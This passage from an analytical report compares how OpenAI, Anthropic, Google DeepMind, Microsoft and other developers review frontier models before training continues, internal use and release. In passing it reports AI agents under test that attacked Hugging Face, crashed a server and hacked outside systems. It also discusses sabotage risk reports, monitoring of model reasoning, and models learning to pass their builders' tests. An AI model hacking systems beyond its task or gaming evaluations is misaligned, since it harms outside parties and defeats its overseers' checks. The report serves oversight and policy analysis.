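OpenAI's employees can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They could then notice if the company launched a model against the group's advice, and raise a concern under company policy. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasons for major deployments, but not the SAG's recommendation, so outsiders can't count how often leadership has overruled the group. OpenAI could add a line to each system card stating whether leadership followed the recommendation, which would take almost no effort and reveal no technical secrets.

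### Should leadership be able to overrule the group?

The 2025 framework still lets OpenAI's leadership decide without the SAG, and it doesn't restrict whom the chief executive may choose as a delegate. The delegate could be the head of research or the executive in charge of the product.

OpenAI's worry about a "filibuster" has some basis. A group that can always ask for one more study can block a launch indefinitely without taking responsibility for refusing it. Delay can also be dangerous if the new release fixes a faulty safeguard. Having one person decide also makes it clear who is responsible if the decision is wrong.

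These reasons don't require as broad a power as leadership has. The framework already has a fast track for the SAG when a risk of severe harm develops quickly, and the group's chair is supposed to coordinate an immediate response with leadership. A deadline would prevent the SAG from blocking a decision by delaying its response. If the SAG had two weeks to respond, leadership could act without it only after that time.

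*AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the SAG. The argument for this is that the chief executive is under more commercial pressure than anyone else in the company, and reviewers who can only advise are most likely to be overruled when that pressure is strongest.

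A veto might achieve less than expected, however, because leadership would still choose the members every year and would have a stronger motive to choose agreeable ones once their votes were binding. Members might also object less readily if each objection cancelled a product instead of starting a discussion. A veto would need to be combined with appointments made independently of leadership.

A smaller change would be to require leadership to send the board's Safety and Security Committee written reasons whenever leadership departs from the SAG's advice. The committee can already review decisions and demand reports, but the framework doesn't require anyone to tell it about an override. With this requirement, the committee would at least know which launches to look at first.

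OpenAI's leaders sometimes hold back a model themselves, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Rules about who decides matter most when leaders want to launch a model and the reviewers don't.

### The board committee that can halt a release

Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board may reverse them or order a different course. The committee gained a stronger position in October 2025, when a restructuring turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

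The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after obtaining a set of concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the restructuring a loss for the public, has gone through the agreements term by term. Several of them concern the review of models:

- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It oversees the company's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, and it has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions in this area.
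- The committee can require measures to reduce risk, up to and including a halt to a model's release.
- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and may observe meetings of the company's board.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders.
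- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

These terms go beyond the Preparedness Framework, which gives the power to reverse a decision to the board as a whole. They are also harder to remove, because OpenAI made these commitments to two state governments, whereas it can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for information or data before the final review had also caused delays on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company. His testimony is evidence that people outside OpenAI's management have slowed its releases, but it leaves open which models were involved, how long the delays lasted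 and whether the models changed as a result.

### What limits the committee

The committee's members are all part-time. To challenge a report on safeguards, they need someone who can question the test methods or rerun a test, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. As of September 2026, the nonprofit also had no chief executive. The committee might have help that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. The campaign wants OpenAI to publish figures for the committee's funding and personnel, which would show whether it does.

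The two boards also overlap almost completely. In September, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who wasn't also on the company's. The agreements required a second such director by late October, and OpenAI had not yet named one. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The legal effect of the overlap is limited because directors on either board must set aside the stockholders' interests on safety questions. But a director who spends most meetings on revenue and fundraising may find it hard to stop thinking about them when a safety question comes up. To help with this, the agreements require annual training for directors who serve on both boards.

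OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The scope matters because OpenAI makes some of its most consequential decisions outside launches. Before its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test that was running and advised that they didn't need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server in early July, the company repaired it and resumed its cyber tests within days. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation, but it isn't publicly known whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. If its right of approval covers only releases, the committee would have no say in decisions like these.

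Not For Private Gain also criticizes testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. He described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The campaign treats this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten the nonprofit's supervisory role. That may be too harsh, because Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers. The nonprofit's lack of safety researchers is better evidence for the campaign's case than Taylor's wording.

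On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor its tests. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, which is meant to supervise the company. No court has ruled on the claims. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, said the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

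### How OpenAI's newer documents treat the reviewers

The SAG has a smaller role in the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. When OpenAI writes down why it accepts a model's risks, it draws on advice from the SAG and outside experts "as available and appropriate". It isn't clear whether that qualification applies only to the outside experts or also to the SAG. For Europe, the framework adds the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as another overseer.

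Not For Private Gain objects that this document doesn't make the SAG responsible for approving threat models, deciding when a model has crossed a capability threshold, or judging whether safeguards are sufficient. California can penalize OpenAI for breaching the document, so the campaign doubts OpenAI's commitment to promises that appear only in the older and stricter Preparedness Framework. The objection is partly right. OpenAI hasn't abandoned the SAG's duties, since the new document refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that sets them out. But it cites the appendix only for "additional detail", which is much weaker than repeating the duties as commitments.

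The SAG also has less influence over changes to the new Frontier Governance Framework. It reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes recommendations on them, but it is only one of several groups and officers who may propose updates to the new framework. The legal department runs that update process, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board for oversight.

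Astra, the model whose cyber capability OpenAI thought might be Critical, exposed a larger gap. The Preparedness Framework tells OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), by early August 2026 OpenAI was still assessing Astra and had paused any work on it that didn't meet tighter security requirements. It planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate the model before deployment. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run, and it went on to classify Astra as Critical. The framework's April 2025 text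 had still not changed when Not For Private Gain published its report in September.

The campaign accuses OpenAI of improvising safeguards that it should have specified in advance. OpenAI could reply that, outside the framework, it did specify isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, better protection for the model's weights, and more monitoring. The framework doesn't state where the safeguards must appear. But they have to meet a Critical standard, and the framework doesn't contain one. This weakens the reviewers as well as the public. A member of the SAG who thought Astra's safeguards were inadequate couldn't have pointed to a written requirement that they failed, which makes an objection much easier for an executive to dismiss.

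The reported changes to the framework concern safeguards more than decision-making. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* listed regular monitoring and added protections against dangerous cyber capabilities. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with training runs until the runs met the new requirements, however long that took. Such a stop is effective, but it comes from management and doesn't give the SAG any more power to impose one itself. By late September OpenAI was also working on a framework for safety cases in training.

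In a post of 18 November 2026 on how it manages risk from training to deployment, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Its 2025 framework is firmer, making the SAG responsible for assessing residual risk in every deployment the framework covers.

The new wording could mean that the SAG's review has become optional. It could also mean that the SAG can now review more kinds of decisions, while its review of launches remains compulsory. The post covers decisions at every stage of a model's development, including many during training that the older framework never sent to the SAG, and the group could hardly review them all. OpenAI could make this clear by listing the decisions that must go to the SAG.

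## How do Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and other developers arrange the review?

Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer approve the company's account of the risks its models pose, after colleagues have looked for faults in it. At Google DeepMind, an internal body decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and staff who don't build the models run some of the tests. Executives make that decision at Microsoft. Other developers publish less, and a few have published nothing about who reviews a model.

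### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, centres on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each launch. Each report covers every model that Anthropic offers to the public, plus any internally deployed model that poses significantly greater risks than earlier models. It gives the residual risk for each threat and explains whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis.

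Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a report. The company then seeks internal feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and usually consults trusted outsiders. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any launch plans that depend on it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose most of its directors.

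Sending the feedback with the report is a strength because it lets directors read objections that the chief executive rejected, although only after the decision. By contrast, OpenAI doesn't require its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to record dissent.

The policy names the chief executive "and" the RSO, so either of them can apparently withhold approval. That is stricter than the "or" in Meta's framework. Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if the two disagree, or who appoints and dismisses the RSO. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became RSO in October 2024. He can probably stand up to the chief executive better than most employees could because he is a co-founder, but his job as chief science officer also gives him an interest in releasing the models the researchers have made.

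The RSO also approves individual development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, and interprets the policy when its wording is unclear. The RSO therefore both makes decisions and interprets the rules for them.

### What Anthropic's reviewers can hold a launch to

Anthropic used to commit to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, ended that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances.

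Under the old policy, a reviewer could object that a model's safeguards fell short of a required standard. Now the reviewer may have to argue that the benefits don't justify the risk, which an executive can dispute much more easily. The policy still requires a "strong argument" for safety in some cases, but Anthropic commits to delaying a model that lacks one only if the model is "highly capable" and the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It makes a similar commitment for cases where all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk.

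A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has dramatically sped up AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls this "a very high bar". Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but a reviewer can't cite that as a rule.

### The board, the trust and the staff

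The board and the trust don't normally approve a Risk Report, but both must do so if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Extra approval makes sense here because "everyone else is doing it" is a tempting argument for a company under pressure. But Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether the role is major. If the chief executive and the RSO do, they could avoid the extra approval by justifying the decision on other grounds.

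In April 2026, the trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that the trust had not requested a review of the August report and thinks it should request one next time. A review would give the trust a second opinion, but the trust would still have no vote on the launch.

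Anthropic also shares its unredacted reports with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it shared them with all staff who had regular clearance, but those staff now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. Even 200 readers are far more than any review group has, and one of them might spot a false statement about a safeguard.

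Anthropic's employees can report breaches of its policy anonymously. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), at least one recipient must be a director. This avoids a flaw in Meta's procedure, which sends every complaint to the Chief AI Officer, among others, even when the complaint is about that officer. Anthropic's policy doesn't make the same provision for complaints about its chief executive, who also approves the reports.

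About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) also lists a more worrying lapse, in which some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it make several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk to be low. A procedural reviewer can easily find a late test, which usually does little harm, but may miss a weak test that makes a dangerous model look safe, because the test can still satisfy the procedure.

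### Anthropic's internal critics

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for ways the company's own safety methods and arguments could fail. In 2025 the company had the team criticise a complete risk report as a trial. In that report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that the model takes of its own accord and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

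Two employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote the internal critique. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the exercise, the critics had all the information the report's writers had. They checked the facts and analyzed many of the results themselves. They could read the passages that Anthropic (2025) had removed from the public version, and the company asked them to judge whether the removals were reasonable.

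The critics agreed with the report's estimate of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it. METR reached a similar view in a separate outside review. Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and working with the reviewers led them to revise their threat models substantially, and supported changes in training meant to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. The writers didn't accept every concern, and they published the report without settling the remaining disagreements.

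This is good evidence that assigned critics can improve a safety argument, but much weaker evidence that they can stop a launch. Claude Opus 4 went on sale in May 2025, and the writers didn't finish the report until late October. Anthropic's policy didn't yet require such a report, and the critics agreed with the report's conclusion, so nobody learned what would have happened if they had rejected it. The critics also took part in several rounds of revision, which probably improved the report but meant that they were judging a text they had helped to shape.

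The team had a similar role in February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided that the model did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore wrote a sabotage report on this model as well. Anthropic planned to publish the report shortly after the launch, so outsiders could not question it beforehand.

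The internal critics and Anthropic's broader technical staff could read the redacted text. Anthropic also gave a draft of the critique to METR (2026), which was reviewing the same report. This is useful because employees may see a weakness they can't discuss in public, and an outside reviewer can follow it up.

In August 2026 Anthropic also had a Claude model review the draft Risk Report and published the model's criticisms. Mowshowitz points out that one of them matched his own worry that a company which knows how it will measure its models may end up shaping them to do well on those measures. A model can read a report of almost 200 pages quickly and has no career to put at risk by criticizing it. But Anthropic trained this model, and part of the report is about whether models like it can be trusted, so its agreement should count for little, though its criticisms are useful as extra objections.

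The August report also rated the risk from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic changed its February rating to match. The company's own process had approved the earlier rating, so that process probably underestimated the risk.

Anthropic's policy requires internal feedback but doesn't name the stress-testing team or anyone else to provide it, so the company could replace its critics with a few friendly readers and still comply. It would help to name the team in the policy and to require that the critique be finished before the launch decision.

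### Google DeepMind's unnamed approver

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses two kinds of capability threshold. At a Critical Capability Level, a model without safeguards might contribute to severe harm. Version 3.1, published in April, added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. Google DeepMind accepts the risk of a model that reaches neither level. If a model reaches either, staff must assess its residual risk, and at a Critical Capability Level they must also write a safety case.

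Before an external launch of such a model, "the appropriate governance function" must decide that the residual risk is acceptable. The same rule applies to high-risk internal deployment if the threshold concerns misalignment or the automation of AI research. On paper, this body has more power than OpenAI's SAG, which only advises. If staff materially change a safety case after the launch, this body must review it again.

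The body has wide discretion. It can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, how often people have tried similar misuse, and whether competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker protection. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and it calls its approach "balancing safety with innovation". The body can also let a small group of trusted testers use a model before staff have fully assessed its capabilities.

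Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers governance in a single paragraph. It calls responsibilities for risk "clearly defined" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, but it doesn't name the review body, and outsiders can't tell from it who sits on that body or whether the model's builders do. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section "thin" and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

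In its responsibility report, Google (2026) identifies a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. This is probably the body the framework refers to. Applications built on the models go through separate reviews, some by central risk experts. These reviews can consider tools that an application adds to the model, but each set of reviewers may assume that the other has dealt with a problem.

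Google also has an AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Directors can hear about risks through the council, but Google describes it as a complement to the launch forums and doesn't say that it can stop a release.

Google's 2025 documents were more specific. The February 2025 framework listed three councils that might approve the company's response when a model came close to a critical level. One of them, the Responsibility and Safety Council, made the release decisions for Gemini 2.5, according to the model cards. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, was one of its two chairs. She was a senior manager of the company that wanted to launch the models, though she didn't build them.

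### Tests that the builders can't see

The Gemini 2.5 model cards also describe "assurance evaluations", which people outside the model development team carry out before a release. These testers tell the development team in general terms what went wrong but withhold the prompts they used. The full results go to the people who decide on the release.

An example with invented numbers shows why holding back the prompts matters. Suppose the builders have 500 dangerous questions and train a model until it answers only 2% of them unsafely. The separate team then asks 500 different questions on the same topics and gets unsafe answers to 12%. The model has probably learned to recognise the builders' questions, but not to refuse the full range of dangerous requests. If the builders had the second set, they could train that figure down to 2% as well, and it would no longer indicate how the model handles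 other dangerous questions.

A general finding, such as "weak on requests disguised as fiction", lets the builders fix the problem without seeing the exact wording of the test questions. Each round of feedback still leaks some information, so the testers have to keep writing new ones.

The assurance evaluations mainly check whether a model follows Google's content policies. For tests of dangerous capabilities, Google's current framework says internal and external experts are brought in "as needed" and doesn't require the testers to come from outside the development team. Google could extend the stricter arrangement for assurance evaluations to these tests, where a mistake would do the most harm.

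### Microsoft's executive sign-off

The February 2025 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* has staff measure a model's dangerous capabilities before and after adding safeguards. They then write a recommendation for the executive officers in charge of Microsoft's AI governance programme. The recommendation must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the residual risk, and that the company can deploy the model securely. The officers or their delegates make the final decision.

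Microsoft's executives must also check that the staff made an honest attempt to find out what the model can do. This duty is unusual and sensible, because a well-argued recommendation can still rest on half-hearted tests. But an executive can't check this without technical help, and Microsoft doesn't say who would provide it. It also doesn't say whether the people who write the recommendation are independent of the people who build the model.

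Executives who run a governance programme are probably less attached to a launch than those who run the laboratory, as Meta's Chief AI Officer does. Microsoft's framework is also subject to internal audit and board oversight, which gives the company something close to a third line of defence. Auditors could find out whether executives approved launches without proper test results.

Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most advanced models before release. Neither Microsoft's 2025 framework nor OpenAI's approval rules give this board a role, so it's unclear whether it still reviews launches.

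### Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA and others

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, also from February 2025, requires the testing team to report any model that crosses a critical threshold to the senior vice president whose organisation developed it, the chief security officer and a company lawyer. Senior leaders then review the safeguards and decide whether to launch the model. Sending the report to all three people makes it harder for the senior vice president to hide the result. Amazon doesn't specify whether the security officer can block a launch that the other leaders want.

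xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 assigns an owner to each major risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. An owner makes it clear whom to blame if nobody acts, but xAI doesn't describe a separate group that would question the owner's judgement. Mowshowitz recalls that Elon Musk, who runs the company, said it had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. If so, the builders are reviewing their own work.

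NVIDIA's framework matches the approver to the risk. Engineering teams document the results for low-risk models, the head of a business unit approves riskier ones, and the riskiest need approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. This system depends heavily on the first risk rating, because a team that rates its own model's risk too low can avoid the committee.

Mistral, a French developer, and Zhipu, a Chinese one, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but neither was on METR's December 2025 list of companies with published policies. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, wasn't on the list either. These companies may well review their models before release, but none had by then published a policy of this kind where outsiders could learn who does the review or who decides.

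### Four designs and the faults each can find

These companies use four main review designs: builders with ad hoc reviewers, a standing group, a separate internal testing team, and an assigned critic. Each is good at finding different faults. A failure at Anthropic is a useful test of all four.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on any of the traffic through the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging, so staff could look for dangerous exchanges only by going back to the raw transcripts.

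Meta relies on the people who built the system to review the remaining risk, and adds other reviewers when needed. Builders know how the system runs, and an engineer who changed a setting would be most likely to remember it. They are worse at questioning a habit or assumption that the whole team shares. An outside specialist might question it, but only if someone thinks to invite one.

A standing group, such as OpenAI's SAG, reviews one launch after another, so it can notice when a team reuses last year's excuse and can hold every team to the same standard. Google DeepMind's governance function works similarly but also has the power to approve. The weakness of such a group is that it mostly reads what other people write. A report could accurately describe how the classifiers protect public users but omit the contractors, and the group would probably miss the gap unless it asked for a list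 of every way to access the model.

A separate testing team like Google's is the best of the four at catching a model that has learned to pass its builders' tests. But because testers can find faults only in the version and setting they test, the team would probably have attacked the public product, where the classifiers were working, and passed it.

Anthropic assigns critics to challenge the argument. A good critic would ask for evidence that the classifiers covered all the traffic. But the stress-testing team's reviews of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 covered sabotage by models, not misuse by people, and a company can't expect critics assigned to one threat to examine the others. Critics may also miss facts that nobody has written down.

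A company could combine these designs fairly cheaply, although the reviewers would all still be its employees. A critic could choose some of the questions that a separate team then tests, and a standing group could refuse to meet until it had findings from both.

The table compares the main internal reviewers at each company. "Not stated" means the answer isn't in the company's main published rules on the review.

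| Company and reviewers | Who appoints them? | To whom do they report? | What may they see? | Can they stop or delay a launch? | May they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: research or product teams, others "as needed" | Not stated | Chief AI Officer, through the Director of Alignment and Risk | Not stated; trainers can't see some tests | They advise; the Chief AI Officer decides | Not stated |
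| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership, for one year at a time | Company leadership | Both reports and all other relevant materials | They can ask for more tests; leadership can overrule them | Not stated |
| Anthropic: staff who give feedback, including critics | Not stated | Chief executive and RSO; the board and trust see the feedback later | Unredacted report for at least 200 staff | They advise; the chief executive and RSO decide | No general right stated; Anthropic released the 2025 critique |
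| Google DeepMind: "appropriate governance function" | Not stated | Not stated | Residual-risk assessment, and a safety case at critical levels | Yes, it must accept the residual risk | Not stated |
| Microsoft: staff who write the recommendation | Not stated | Executive officers for AI governance | Test results before and after safeguards | They advise; the executive officers decide | Not stated |
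| Amazon: testing team | Not stated | Senior leadership | Not stated | They report; senior leaders decide | Not stated |
| xAI: risk owners | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| NVIDIA: independent committee, for the riskiest models | Not stated | Not stated | Detailed risk assessment | Yes, its approval is required | Not stated |
| Mistral, Zhipu and DeepSeek (no policy in METR's 2025 count) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

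## When does the review take place, and what escapes it?

Companies' firmest rules apply just before public release. Their rules for training, use by staff, small trials on users and updates are newer or looser. A model can therefore change a good deal, or do a lot of work inside the company, before anyone has to judge its residual risk again.

METR found that company policies typically provide for tests during training, before deployment and afterwards. But staff can run tests every week without anyone having to decide whether the work should continue. The table shows when OpenAI and Meta call for a judgement about risk. OpenAI's entry on internal deployment comes from its November 2026 post, and its other entries come from its 2025 framework.

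| Moment | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| During training | If forecasts suggest severe risk before release, or the model reaches Critical capability | If further development could itself contribute to a catastrophe |
| Before internal deployment | Always | Regular assessments of internal use |
| Before a limited test on users | If the model might cross a threshold that no existing Safeguards Report addresses | If the model is probably more capable than earlier ones in a dangerous area |
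| Before public release | Every frontier model | Every frontier model |
| After an update | If the old reports no longer fit, or abilities rise unexpectedly | If dangerous abilities increase materially |
| After an incident | If there is evidence that safeguards are failing | If the incident is major |

### Why a review at release can come too late

A review at release is enough only if a model can do little harm before then. That was a fair assumption for chatbots that only answered testers' questions. But companies now let unfinished models write and run code, and their employees use new models for real work before customers can.

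OpenAI's models were still being tested when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so a review timed to public release would have come too late to prevent the attack. Anthropic has had the same problem. In September, The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that the company had disclosed a fourth case of its models hacking outside systems during tests.

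An unreleased model can also cause harm if someone steals it. The thief gets the weights without the filters and account checks that the company planned to add at launch. If staff use a faulty model to write training examples or grade another model's answers, the fault may also pass to the faulty model's successor, even if the company never releases the faulty model.

Reviewing earlier is also difficult, because the model isn't finished and some of its safeguards don't exist yet. Early reviewers have to judge whether it is safe to keep training the model in its current environment, rather than whether it is safe to sell. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its November post. During training, when the model's behaviour is less certain, OpenAI relies more on sealed-off environments and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on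 controls in the surrounding system.

Astra shows how useful an early check can be. OpenAI announced its concern about the model's cyber abilities on 7 August, while Astra was still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused its less secure work on the model and began monitoring every use of it as an agent, including in training and tests. If OpenAI had first measured these abilities just before launch, that work could have continued for weeks under weaker controls.

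### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's 2025 framework already allows for a review during training. If forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI picks a checkpoint (a saved version of the unfinished model) and applies the framework to it. This works only if the forecast is accurate. Astra's worrying results emerged over a few days, and a company that hadn't expected them might not have chosen a checkpoint in time.

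Google DeepMind's 2025 councils depended less on forecasts. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), their review began when a model reached an "alert threshold", which could happen even if no launch was planned.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, which can make it much better at acting on its own. The model changes during the run, so an approval given only at the start would soon be out of date.

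OpenAI's proposed guidelines say that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any one of them should be able to veto the training run, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The reviewers would include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has no veto over a launch. If OpenAI adopts the guidelines in full, its head of safety will have more formal power to stop a training run than the SAG has to stop the launch of the finished model.

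Some of these reviewers would be building the model, so they would have an interest in continuing. Individual vetoes reduce this problem because the head of safety could stop the work without winning a vote. OpenAI also wants the senior managers who run the training to be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and wants both to count in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but it could also tempt them to understate an incident.

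Two other guidelines cover what happens after a training run starts. Training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. Staff should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers, so that they can undo its effects. OpenAI has begun to put the guidelines into practice and expects to revise them.

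### A shared limit on how far training can go

OpenAI's next proposal would apply to the whole industry. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reported on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. He proposed that developers agree on limits that no company would cross until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026).

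The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. Developers can calculate perplexity at any point in training, well before they have a product to test, so they can use it to decide when to stop and hold a review.

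But perplexity doesn't measure danger directly. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to break into computers while hardly improving its ability to predict ordinary text. Companies would also have to use the same text and scoring method for their results to be comparable. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI wants other evaluations alongside perplexity and has published figures for its own models as a step towards common benchmarks.

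Such a limit would determine when a review takes place, but someone would still have to judge whether monitoring had improved enough. Pachocki didn't specify the first limit or when it would take effect. The main advantage is that all the leading developers would have to wait. OpenAI says pausing its work in September hurt its competitive position, and a developer can more easily grant a reviewer's request for another month of tests if its rivals face the same delay.

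### Before employees use the model

Internal deployment deserves its own review because employees often give a model more access than customers would. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, another report from the Chinese site IT之家, OpenAI's staff can connect a model to the wider internet, workplace messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure. A model that misbehaves with this access could read confidential plans or alter the systems meant to monitor it.

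OpenAI has broadened its rules on internal deployment. Its 2025 framework covered internal agents only if they were significant and substantially advanced the capability frontier. For a model with High cyber capability, it required safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale" internal deployment, so small trials were exempt from that requirement. In November 2026, OpenAI described a process in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to any internal deployment.

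The timing of Meta's review is less clear. Meta counts internal use as one kind of deployment and promises to assess residual risk "before deployment", which suggests a review before staff get the model. But its specific rule on internal use only commits it to assess the risk regularly, which could mean after staff have used a model for weeks, and to send summaries to the authorities "as appropriate". Google DeepMind's approval rule for internal deployment doesn't cover misuse, so a model whose main danger is its knowledge of biology could reach staff without approval.

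Anthropic introduced a waiting period on 30 November 2026. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to advance future models. Anthropic presents this as an experiment that gives researchers time to examine the model first.

The wait is useful but narrow, because it exempts work on alignment, security and safety and doesn't stop employees from using the model for other jobs. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Reviewers may find something alarming in those 14 days, but the rule as announced doesn't require anyone to declare the model safe on day 15. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to start with a wait of 60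 to 90 days, which suggests he considers two weeks a modest beginning.

Anthropic has sometimes gone further than its new rule. It limited the internal use of one model while testing continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. It has also raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and postponed that training from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company now assesses the safety of major new training methods, and how easily it can monitor the resulting models, before it adopts them. This review therefore takes place before the model exists.

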